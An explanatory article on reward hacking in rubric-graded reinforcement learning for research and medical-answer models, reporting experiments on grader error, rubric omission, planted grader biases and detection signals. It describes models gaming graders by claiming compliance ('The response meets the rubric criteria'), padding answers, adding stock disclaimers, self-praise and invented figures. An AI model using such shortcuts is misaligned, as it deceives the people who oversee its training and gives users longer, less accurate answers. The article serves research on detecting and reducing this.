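# Reward hacking in deep research agents: how report writers exploit rubric rewards and how far synthetic rubrics reduce it

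## How report-writing agents are trained with rubrics

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer such products, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). Shao, Asai and colleagues released an open agent, DR Tulu, in a 2026 paper of the same name.

Developers often improve report-writing agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A maths solution can be scored with an answer key, but a long report has none, so a second language model usually scores it against a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric. Because this score is only a proxy for quality, an agent trained for long enough can learn to raise it without making the report more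 useful to the reader. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### What the agent does

Suppose a city council asks an agent whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The agent first thinks by writing out a plan to find lifetime costs, check how batteries behave in winter, and look for cities that have already switched. Then it searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal set of tools for this. A search command returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short snippets, and a fetch command returns the full text of one page.

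The model adds the results of each search to the text it is working from, so later searches can build on earlier ones. When it stops searching, it writes the report and wraps individual claims in tags that point to a source. Shao and colleagues describe this process as four actions (think, tool, answer, cite), with the model picking one at each step. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) divides it more finely into planning, searching, reading, analysing and synthesising. It contrasts this process with simpler retrieval systems, which typically pass the text they find straight into an answer.

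Writing a report can go wrong in ways that looking up a fact cannot. Yu and colleagues distinguish deep research agents, which write reports, from deep search agents, which look for specific facts, and list the typical faults of the former. An agent may rely on an early source and ignore a later one that contradicts it, or drift from the question as its notes accumulate. It may also make a claim that none of its sources contains, often because the report's structure requires information that the search did not find. This last fault matters a great deal for rubrics, because a rubric is largely a list of things the report must contain.

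### Why practice on short answers is not enough

Developers trained most open research agents on questions with short answers because a program can check them. For example, if the question is which company built a city's first electric bus, the program compares the agent's answer with a stored one and awards 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* that public test sets such as GAIA and BrowseComp provide suitable target answers.

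A program can't grade a report by matching it to a reference answer. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to the many dimensions of report quality, such as factual support, coverage and the handling of contradictory evidence, whose importance changes with the question. A single checker or fixed score is rarely enough. Training on short-answer questions also gives an agent no reason to learn what to include in a long document or how to cite a source for each claim.

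Shao and colleagues measured the gap by running existing open agents on four sets of long-form questions, with a language model grading the answers against criteria that people had written or checked. Search-R1-7B and ASearcher-Web-7B, both trained on short-answer questions, averaged 14.9 and 10.3 points. Qwen3-8B, a general language model given search results in its prompt, averaged 36.5.

The comparison is rough. None of the existing open agents outputs citations, which greatly lowers their scores on one of the four question sets. Two other agents trained mainly on short-answer questions, WebExplorer-8B and the much larger Tongyi DeepResearch, beat the plain model with averages of 44.4 and 50.0. The same group ran a cleaner test on its own training data. Before reinforcement learning, its model learned by imitating long and short worked examples. Leaving out the long examples lowered its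 scores on every set of long-form questions, while leaving out the short ones hardly changed them.

### Rubrics, graders and the reward

The word rubric comes from education, where it means a marking scheme. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can check independently of one another. Each criterion is written in plain language and has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. The grader uses some criteria to score a broad quality such as coherence, and others to answer a yes-or-no question about a single fact.

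Here is an invented rubric for the bus question, with two invented reports:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the lifetime cost of an electric bus and of a diesel bus | 3 | met | met |
| Explains how cold weather affects range | 2 | met | met |
| Describes the charging equipment the depot would need | 2 | not met | met |
| Names a city that already runs electric buses | 1 | met | met |
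| **Score** | | **6/8 = 0.75** | **8/8 = 1.00** |

Report A is accurate throughout but leaves out charging. Report B touches on everything, but the agent that wrote it found no lifetime cost for an electric bus and made one up.

The training grader is the language model whose scores serve as the reward in training; papers also call it the judge or the verifier. It reads the report and returns a verdict on each criterion. Shao and colleagues combine the verdicts like this:

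$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Criterion *k* has weight $w_k$, and the grader gives it a verdict $g_k$ from 0 (unmet) to 1 (met). The score is the sum of $w_k g_k$ over all criteria, divided by the sum of the positive weights. All the weights in the bus rubric are positive, so the restriction to positive weights makes no difference yet.

Groups differ in how finely they grade each criterion. Shao and colleagues allow half marks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion from 0 to 4 and rescales the result, while *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) marks each criterion only as met or unmet. The rubric score is sometimes only part of the reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, it makes up half the total, and the other half is divided among correct formatting (0.2), citation quality (0.2)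 and sufficient use of the search tool (0.1).

A reference grader is a stronger model, or a panel of models, that researchers use to check the training grader's scores but not to train the agent. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and they warn that it is "not ground truth", since models can share failings. Cost is one reason not to use such a panel in training, where the grader has to score every criterion of every report.

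### Where the criteria come from

People often write the rubrics used in tests. HealthBench, a medical test set of 5,000 conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote. In training, each of several thousand questions needs its own rubric, and Lv and colleagues consider it impractical to have experts write them all. Most training therefore relies on synthetic rubrics, which a language model writes.

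In the simplest case, the model writes a rubric from memory, without searching. This is called a closed-book rubric. For the council's question, it could require lifetime costs but could not reflect a fall in battery prices that came after the model's training data. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives the rubric-writing model a reference answer and has it label each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). Shao and colleagues still count this approach as closed-book, because the reference answers come from a language model with limited and dated knowledge.

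To write a search-based rubric, a model retrieves documents on the question and then writes the criteria with those documents in its prompt. This widens what the rubric can cover, but the model still has to infer from the question what a good report would contain. Zhu, Wei and colleagues instead start by gathering documents on a topic. They break the topic into sub-questions that the documents can answer, then write the training question and its criteria together. Lv and colleagues train a rubric generator on human experts' choices of the better of two reports, until its criteria tend to rank the reports as the experts did.

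A rubric can stay fixed during training or evolve, gaining and losing criteria as the agent's reports change so that it can penalize new faults. DR Tulu's evolving rubrics draw on the agent's search results as well as its reports. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also derives new criteria by comparing responses during training, but according to Shao and colleagues, it does not use outside documents.

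### How GRPO turns scores into behaviour

Most of the research groups above that train with rubric scores use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for maths problems.

1. The current model answers the same question several times. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. For a research agent, each answer is a complete session of searching and writing.
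2. The training grader scores every answer in the group.
3. A program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage: $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean}(R)) / \text{std}(R)$.
4. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each update, and a penalty for straying far from a reference copy of the model, keep the changes gradual.
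5. The updated model moves on to the next questions.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional model to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory. But an answer's advantage is then measured only against the other answers in its group, which is why GRPO often uses far more samples per question than other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Each sample takes a lot of compute when it is a research session. Zhu, Wei and colleagues estimate that earlier systems used thousands to tens of thousands of GPU-hours.

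A criterion that every report in the group meets has no effect on their order, because it adds the same amount to each score and the subtraction removes it. If all the reports get the same score, none of them is reinforced.

If reports A and B form a group of two in one training round, their scores of 0.75 and 1.00 have an average of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.125, so A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1. The advantages are equal and opposite because the group has only two reports; larger groups produce a range of values. The update makes reports like B more likely. It applies the same advantage to every token in B, so it reinforces the sentence with the made-up cost as much as the rest of the report. Over thousands of questions, this reward encourages the agent to supply a number whenever the rubric is likely to call for one.

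### When the score and the quality part ways

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a proxy reward, which training optimizes, with the true reward, which captures what the designers want. The pair is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

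$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

*J* is the average reward that a way of behaving earns. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic can reverse the order, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A robot that follows it leaves the owner with a dirtier house. How much a proxy can safely leave out depends on how much the missing parts matter together, compared with the parts it includes. If the council would rather have report A than report B but its rubric scores B higher, the rubric is hackable in this sense.

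Skalse and colleagues also prove that if an agent can behave in any way, including by choosing randomly among behaviors, a pair of rewards is hackable unless both rank all behaviors the same way or one of them is constant. No realistic rubric will meet that standard. However, the theorem shows only that hacking is possible, and they acknowledge that their definition is conservative. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular agent will hack a particular rubric.

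Their definition requires true quality to fall. Work on rubrics tends to use the term more broadly, for any case in which the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. A shortcut is a specific behaviour that earns reward without the intended work, such as copying passages word for word from a source to score well on citations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found the same pattern before rubric training, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Optimizing a learned reward first raised and then lowered true quality, with a larger reward model used as a stand-in for true quality.

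A rubric-based reward can be wrong because of the grader or the rubric. Suppose a criterion requires the lifetime costs of both an electric bus and a diesel bus, and a third report gives only the electric bus's cost. If a careless grader awards the 3 points anyway, that is grader error, since a careful grader using the same rubric would not. Report B illustrates rubric omission. It gives both costs, and no criterion covers where the figures come from, so even a flawless grader would award the points.

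Mahmoud and colleagues use experiments to separate grader error from omissions in the rubric. To find grader error, they have the reference panel score the same reports against the same rubric. To find omissions, they ask strong models to compare reports twice, once with the rubric and once without it, and look for cases where the models' preference changes. Grader error can also be systematic, and *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that models in training exploit hidden biases in the grader, which rewording the criteria may not remove.

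To fix the omission in the bus rubric, the council's advisers add a negative criterion, which lowers the score when a report has a named fault. Theirs is "gives a figure that no cited source supports", with a weight of −3. Report B now scores (8 − 3)/8 = 0.625, and report A stays at 0.75. The average is 0.6875, the advantages become +1 for A and −1 for B, and GRPO pushes the agent towards reports like A. Report B had been ahead by the 2 points for charging, so a weight of −1 would have kept it ahead, and −2 would have produced a tie, from which the agent would have learned nothing.

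For negative criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for avoiding the fault, and they divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Report A then scores 9/11, or about 0.82, and report B scores 8/11, or about 0.73. The reports rank in the same order. Scores stay between 0 and 1, whereas under the formula of Shao and colleagues, a report with enough faults can score below zero.

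Either way, the new criterion is harder to grade. A grader can tell whether the report discusses charging just by reading it, but needs the source to check whether a cost figure has support. The rubric-grading prompt that Shao and colleagues print supplies only the question, the response and one criterion (they score citations separately). If the grader misses the invented figure, report B scores 1.00 again, this time because of grader error.

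## When the grader or the rubric rewards worse answers: experiments in medicine and science

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an experiment that measured grader error and rubric omission separately. They used GRPO with synthetic rubrics to train small language models on medical and science questions, then checked whether higher scores meant better answers.

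Like deep research agents, these models were rewarded with a grader's score against a synthetic rubric, but they answered from memory in at most 2,000 tokens and did not write research reports. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of reward can do to a model, but not how strong the effect is in an agent that works from sources.

### Four training runs

The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it four times, twice on 12,519 medical questions and twice on 19,806 science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same, so a difference between the two runs in a subject should come from the grader. It could also come from chance, because the team had only enough computing power to run each setting once.

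The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with automatically generated rubrics. For each question, several language models draft criteria from the question and a reference answer, and a model merges the drafts into one rubric. A model then compares two of the best available answers and adds stricter criteria meant to separate an exceptional answer from an excellent one. None of these steps searches for documents, so the rubrics are closed-book.

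Li and colleagues print a rubric for the case of a patient whose foot turns red when it rests on the floor, a few weeks after ankle surgery. The rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points. An answer earns 10 points for containing the exact phrase "dependent rubor" and defining it (redness caused by blood pooling in a lowered limb), and 8 more for ending with a disclaimer that includes the words "I am an AI assistant".

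To choose the training graders, Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidate models grade the untrained model's answers to 2,000 questions, then compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini matched it on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors gave too much credit. In science, it gave credit that the panel withheld on 19.8% of criteria. Developers still use graders of this quality because they are much cheaper to run.

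To check the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each grader's verdicts with those of human experts. They used macro-F1, a measure of agreement from 0 to 100 that counts passes and fails equally. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement between human graders. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so on this test it agreed with the experts almost as well as the panel did. The test used answers from older GPT-4 models, and its rubrics differed from those in the training runs.

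### The exploitation rate

When a model's score rises in training, its answers may be getting better, or it may be getting better at triggering the grader's mistakes. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at credit that the model has just gained. They save a copy of the model every 25 training steps, called a checkpoint, and have each copy answer the same 300 test questions. The exploitation rate is the share of newly gained credit that the whole panel rejects:

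$$\text{exploitation rate at checkpoint } t = \frac{\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{New}_t \cap \text{Rej}_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{New}_t} w_c}$$

Each criterion *c* has weight $w_c$. The set $\text{New}_t$ contains the criteria, across all test questions, that the training grader credits at checkpoint *t* but not at the previous one. The set $\text{Rej}_t$ contains the criteria that all three panel models reject at checkpoint *t*. The numerator is the total weight of the criteria that are in both sets.

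Here are four criteria from the ankle rubric, shortened, with invented verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, previous checkpoint | Training grader, this checkpoint | Panel models that accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links the redness to the surgery and the cast | 8 | unmet | met | 3 of 3 |
| Contains "dependent rubor" and defines it | 10 | unmet | met | 0 of 3 |
| Advises telling the surgeon, sooner if warning signs appear | 9 | unmet | met | 1 of 3 |
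| Answers the question of why the foot turns red | 9 | met | met | 0 of 3 |

The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 27. The last criterion is excluded because its credit is not new. The panel unanimously rejects only the criterion about "dependent rubor", so the rate is 10/27, or 37%. If a majority were enough to reject a criterion, the advice about the surgeon would also count and the rate would be 19/27, or 70%. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

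The exploitation rate under the weak grader rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit was credit that no panel model would have given.

The starting levels are poor evidence of hacking. A grader that makes random mistakes will change some verdicts from unmet to met between checkpoints, even if the model has learned nothing, and the formula counts those changes. The climb could also happen without hacking, because once a model stops improving, it gains less genuine credit and random changes make up more of what remains. But random changes would cancel out in the total score, and GPT-4o-mini's total score for the model rose throughout training. The panel's medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, the panel's score went from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at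 0.35. The weak grader did teach the model something useful in the first half of training, but after that it mostly gave credit by mistake.

The medical runs had a similar result on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the model trained under the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. It lost about 19% of its gain based on the checkpoint scores, although the paper's text gives 25%. The model trained under the strong grader finished at 0.316, close to its peak of 0.319.

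Larger models also learned to exploit the weak grader. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under that grader with the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, instead of the 7-billion-parameter main model. The panel scored the larger models' answers higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Under the strong grader, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a strong grader reduces exploitation but doesn't end it. The remaining rate is harder to interpret because the strong grader agreed with human experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the rejected credit may have been deserved. Experiments that plant a known bias in the grader avoid this problem, because the researchers know in advance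 which credit is undeserved.

### How graders go wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and described the mistake in one sentence, leaving out the subject matter. These descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here come from an imaginary report for a city council considering electric buses.

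In 36.0% of the cases, a criterion requires several things and the grader accepts a report that meets only some of them. If the rubric requires the report to compare both the noise and the exhaust fumes of electric and diesel buses, a careless grader might accept "At low speed, electric buses are much quieter than diesel ones." Nearly all of these cases are missing half of what the criterion requires, and the rest are lists that are too short. The grading instructions already tell the grader to reject a criterion if any part of it is unmet. Li and colleagues also instruct the rubric-writing model to test one thing per criterion, but several criteria in the ankle rubric join two requirements with "and".

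In 34.6% of the cases, the grader counts implied content as stated. For example, a criterion might be "explains how cold weather affects range" and the report might say, "Several northern operators schedule shorter routes in January." A reader can guess that cold reduces range, but the report never says so. In about half of these cases, the report omits the required claim, and in the rest it makes the claim but leaves out the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also requires.

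Loose topical matching accounts for the remaining 29.4%. For the criterion "describes the charging equipment the depot would need", the grader accepts "Charging infrastructure is an important consideration for any depot", which is on topic but describes no equipment. Less often, the grader accepts something related but different, such as a city with hybrid buses when the criterion requires one with electric buses.

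The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same for both graders, in both subjects and at every stage of training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from basic limits of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model. The evidence for this is not independent, because GPT-5.4 helped decide which credits were wrong and then explained why.

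In a later experiment on RubricHub's science questions, *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a more blatant version of implied content. The training grader was Qwen3-32B. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize the score. Asked to derive a probability distribution in physics, the trained model listed the parts of a derivation, stated that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it a perfect score of 1.000. A model with different preparation wrote out actual formulas for the same question and got 0.648.

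A keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers for claims of this sort after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues then regraded the flagged answers with the same grader, but told it not to give credit for such claims alone. The run's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, which suggests that at least some grader error comes from how developers instruct the grader and is not a fixed limit. But Wang and colleagues added the instruction only after training, and a model trained with it in place might have found another shortcut.

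Training before reinforcement learning also mattered. The model that wrote out formulas had learned by writing its own answers and using the larger model's probabilities for each next token, rather than by copying whole answers. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that the copied answers may already have contained claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. When they removed the instruction to maximize the score from the larger model's prompt, the student model learned a different shortcut during reinforcement learning, writing outlines that earned credit without the required content.

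### A stopping signal from the model itself

Measuring the exploitation rate requires running three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the model in training and the rubrics.

1. The model writes ten answers to a test question with the rubric in its prompt.
2. The same model computes the average log-probability per token of each answer, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. A log-probability is always zero or below, and a value closer to zero means that the model finds the text more likely.
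3. A program subtracts the first value from the second and averages the result over all answers and 300 questions:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative because the model wrote the answers with the rubric and assigns them a lower probability without it. Suppose the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, a gap of −0.5. If training raises the second average to −1.1 and the first stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.2, which means the model has become more likely to write, without the rubric, the answers it would write with it.

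In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak grader it came closest to zero in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training grader's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so it gave no signal to stop earlier. The practical benefit of using the gap was modest. In the medical runs under the weak grader, across the three model sizes, stopping at the gap's best point would have left the panel score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the training grader's peak.

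Mahmoud and colleagues also checked whether the gap was closing only because the answers written with the rubric were getting worse, and found that they were not getting worse. When the untrained medical model could see the rubric, the panel gave it 0.75. Without the rubric, the model trained under the weak grader never scored above 0.38. The untrained model could already write most of what the criteria required, but it didn't know what they were.

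The signal cannot detect a bad rubric, though, because it measures only how far the model has absorbed the rubric it trained on. Under the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training. A developer relying on this signal would have kept the final medical checkpoint, which the panel judged worse than the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

### When a careful grader prefers the worse answer

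That judgment comes from the second half of the experiment, on rubric omission. Mahmoud and colleagues took the final model from the medical run with the strong grader and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so grading errors are not the main explanation for the reversal.

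Without the rubric, each panel model rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. It saw each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the answer it read first. These are the averages:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
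| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three panel models lowered their overall rating, by between 0.74 and 1.39 points. Mahmoud and colleagues also compare the overall decline in all four runs, apparently using only GPT-5.4's ratings. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The strong grader therefore reduced the decline by more than half in both subjects. Even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without the rubric.

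The judges in these comparisons had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. On the factual scale, one or two false claims meant a 5 and three or four meant a 3, regardless of length. An answer that doubles in length at the same error rate will therefore lose points. Part of the decline thus reflects a preference for short answers stated in the instructions. A patient might well want medical advice judged this way, but a reader who wanted thorough coverage might weigh the same ratings differently.

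The same trained model's overall rating without the rubric fell less on HealthBench questions, by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but those criteria cannot explain this smaller drop, because the model did not train on them and the judges did not see them. Length may be part of the reason, because the model's answers grew 1.7 times longer over training on the HealthBench questions, against 2.8 times on the RubricHub medical questions.

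### Criteria for including and criteria for avoiding

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the reversal comes from what the criteria check. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions by what each one requires of the grader. Criteria that an answer can meet by including something carry 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding something, or about whether the content is correct, carry 8.6%, and 1.1% fit neither group.

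Specific factual statements account for 49.4% of the total weight, and lists of items for another 17.9%. Style and formatting carry 11.3%, safety disclaimers 8.4%, and bare mentions of a topic 3.3%. Only 3.6% of the weight depends on the grader checking that the answer's claims are true.

The trained model improved on the criteria that carried more weight. The share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A disclaimer is among the easiest things for a model to add, since the same sentence about consulting a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

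This imbalance arises partly because it is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead. It was also partly a choice. Li and colleagues tried adding negative criteria to their medical rubrics, but the trained model scored lower on HealthBench with them (63.2) than without them (66.2). They blamed the grader, which judged negative criteria poorly, and kept only positive weights. This reduced grader error but left a larger gap in what the rubrics cover. RubricHub can therefore discourage a mistake only by giving points for avoiding it. For example, one criterion in the ankle rubric rewards an answer for not contradicting the surgeon's instructions. It is the only one of the 30 criteria purely about avoidance, and it carries 8 of the 228 points. No criterion in that rubric limits the answer's length.

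Over the medical run with the strong grader, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question across eight checkpoints, so that differences in difficulty between questions would not distort the result. Answers that met more inclusion criteria were also longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of inclusion criteria met (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to have come from the model making more claims, rather than from each claim being less accurate. Meeting avoidance criteria was unrelated to length.

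Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They did not retrain the model on rubrics with more avoidance criteria or different weights to see whether the decline would shrink.

### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) offered a different explanation, based on experiments with controlled changes to the reward and three training runs per setting. The main medical experiment trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub questions and evaluated it with two measures from HealthBench: the ordinary rubric score, and a score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and training left out, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model scored both. Training raised the ordinary score from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut the score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0.

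Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons. The medical reversal in the earlier experiment is therefore unlikely to be an accident of a single run. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons and the other in 1.2%, so the conclusion there depends on the judge.

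Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding the criteria up. In a weighted sum, every criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet, so a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points on easy, less important criteria. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

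To test this explanation, the experiment kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Limiting length made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone does not explain the loss. The training data does not explain it either, because a model that only imitated the example answers published with RubricHub scored 66.3, better than the untrained model.

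Two thirds of the loss remained after the grouping, and missing criteria could account for much of it. Another test in the same work found evidence of both causes. The untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases were edited to see how the ordinary rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, as the weighted-sum explanation predicts. Rubric omission explains why recommending an unnecessary, high-risk medical test did not lower the reward, since no criterion forbade it.

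Later methods try to repair the rubric or the scoring rule. For example, *RubricArmor* corrects defects in a rubric before training starts, and *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a reward for the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and true.

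## Adding a known bias to the grader

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly had to infer undeserved credit from the verdicts of stronger graders, and an ordinary training grader has several biases that affect its scores at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both problems by adding one known bias to the grader. Their setup, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), uses medical conversations and instruction following, not research reports, and the models neither search nor cite.

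### A bonus on top of the rubric score

Two graders read every answer, both using the model Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the answer against the rubric in the usual way. The other ignores quality and checks for a single behaviour, such as self-praise. If it finds the behaviour, the answer gets a bonus:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b$$

Here *b* is 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if not, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. A perfect answer earns 1 from the rubric, so the behaviour adds half the score of a perfect answer. Training uses the biased score, and the unbiased score is only for comparison.

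Suppose a patient asks about a sore knee. One answer covers causes, exercises and warning signs, and scores 0.7. Another leaves out the warning signs and scores 0.4, but ends with "Feel free to ask if you have more questions!" If the bonus for that phrase raises its score to 0.9, GRPO reinforces the second answer over the better one.

Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instructions with constraints that a grader can check. They tried four biases on each:

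- The lexical bias rewards particular words: "feel free" closings on HealthBench, and "empower" and its relatives on VerInstruct.
- The tone bias rewards blessings and reassuring closings.
- The self-praise bias rewards answers that commend themselves.
- The format bias rewards a rigid structure, which on VerInstruct has three parts.

They also trained a control model on each dataset without any bonus.

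The "unbiased" grader is still an ordinary language model. Two of the researchers regraded answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the grader's by 0.095 on average.

### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues use two signals to date the start of hacking. The first is the gap between the biased and unbiased scores, averaged over all answers at a training step. Each answer's gap is either 0.5 or 0, so the average gap is half the share of answers that get the bonus. An average gap of 0.10 means one answer in five got it. Mistakes by the rubric grader cancel out in the subtraction.

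The second signal is how common the shortcut is among answers with a total score of at least 0.99. A program detects the shortcut by matching text patterns. This group is somewhat biased toward answers that use the shortcut, because they get the bonus and need only 0.49 from the rubric, while other answers need 0.99.

The onset is the first step at which both signals, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. Wang and colleagues try twelve pairs of thresholds, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They use the most common result as the onset and the earliest and latest results as its range. Neither signal requires the unbiased score to fall, so the onset marks when the shortcut takes hold, which may not be when quality starts to decline.

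In the HealthBench run that rewarded "feel free", for example, the phrase was slightly less common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Both signals passed the loosest thresholds at step 91 and had passed the strictest by step 95, when at least 24% of all answers were getting the bonus and at least 30% of the top-scoring ones contained the phrase. The phrase's prevalence reached 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111.

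The trained model scored 44.4 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the control, so the run lost about two thirds of the improvement that training would otherwise have brought. Self-praise did more damage, leaving the model at 36.1, which is 6.7 points below the untrained model.

### What makes a bias easy to find

Wang and colleagues use the term discoverability for how soon training finds a bias. It varied widely:

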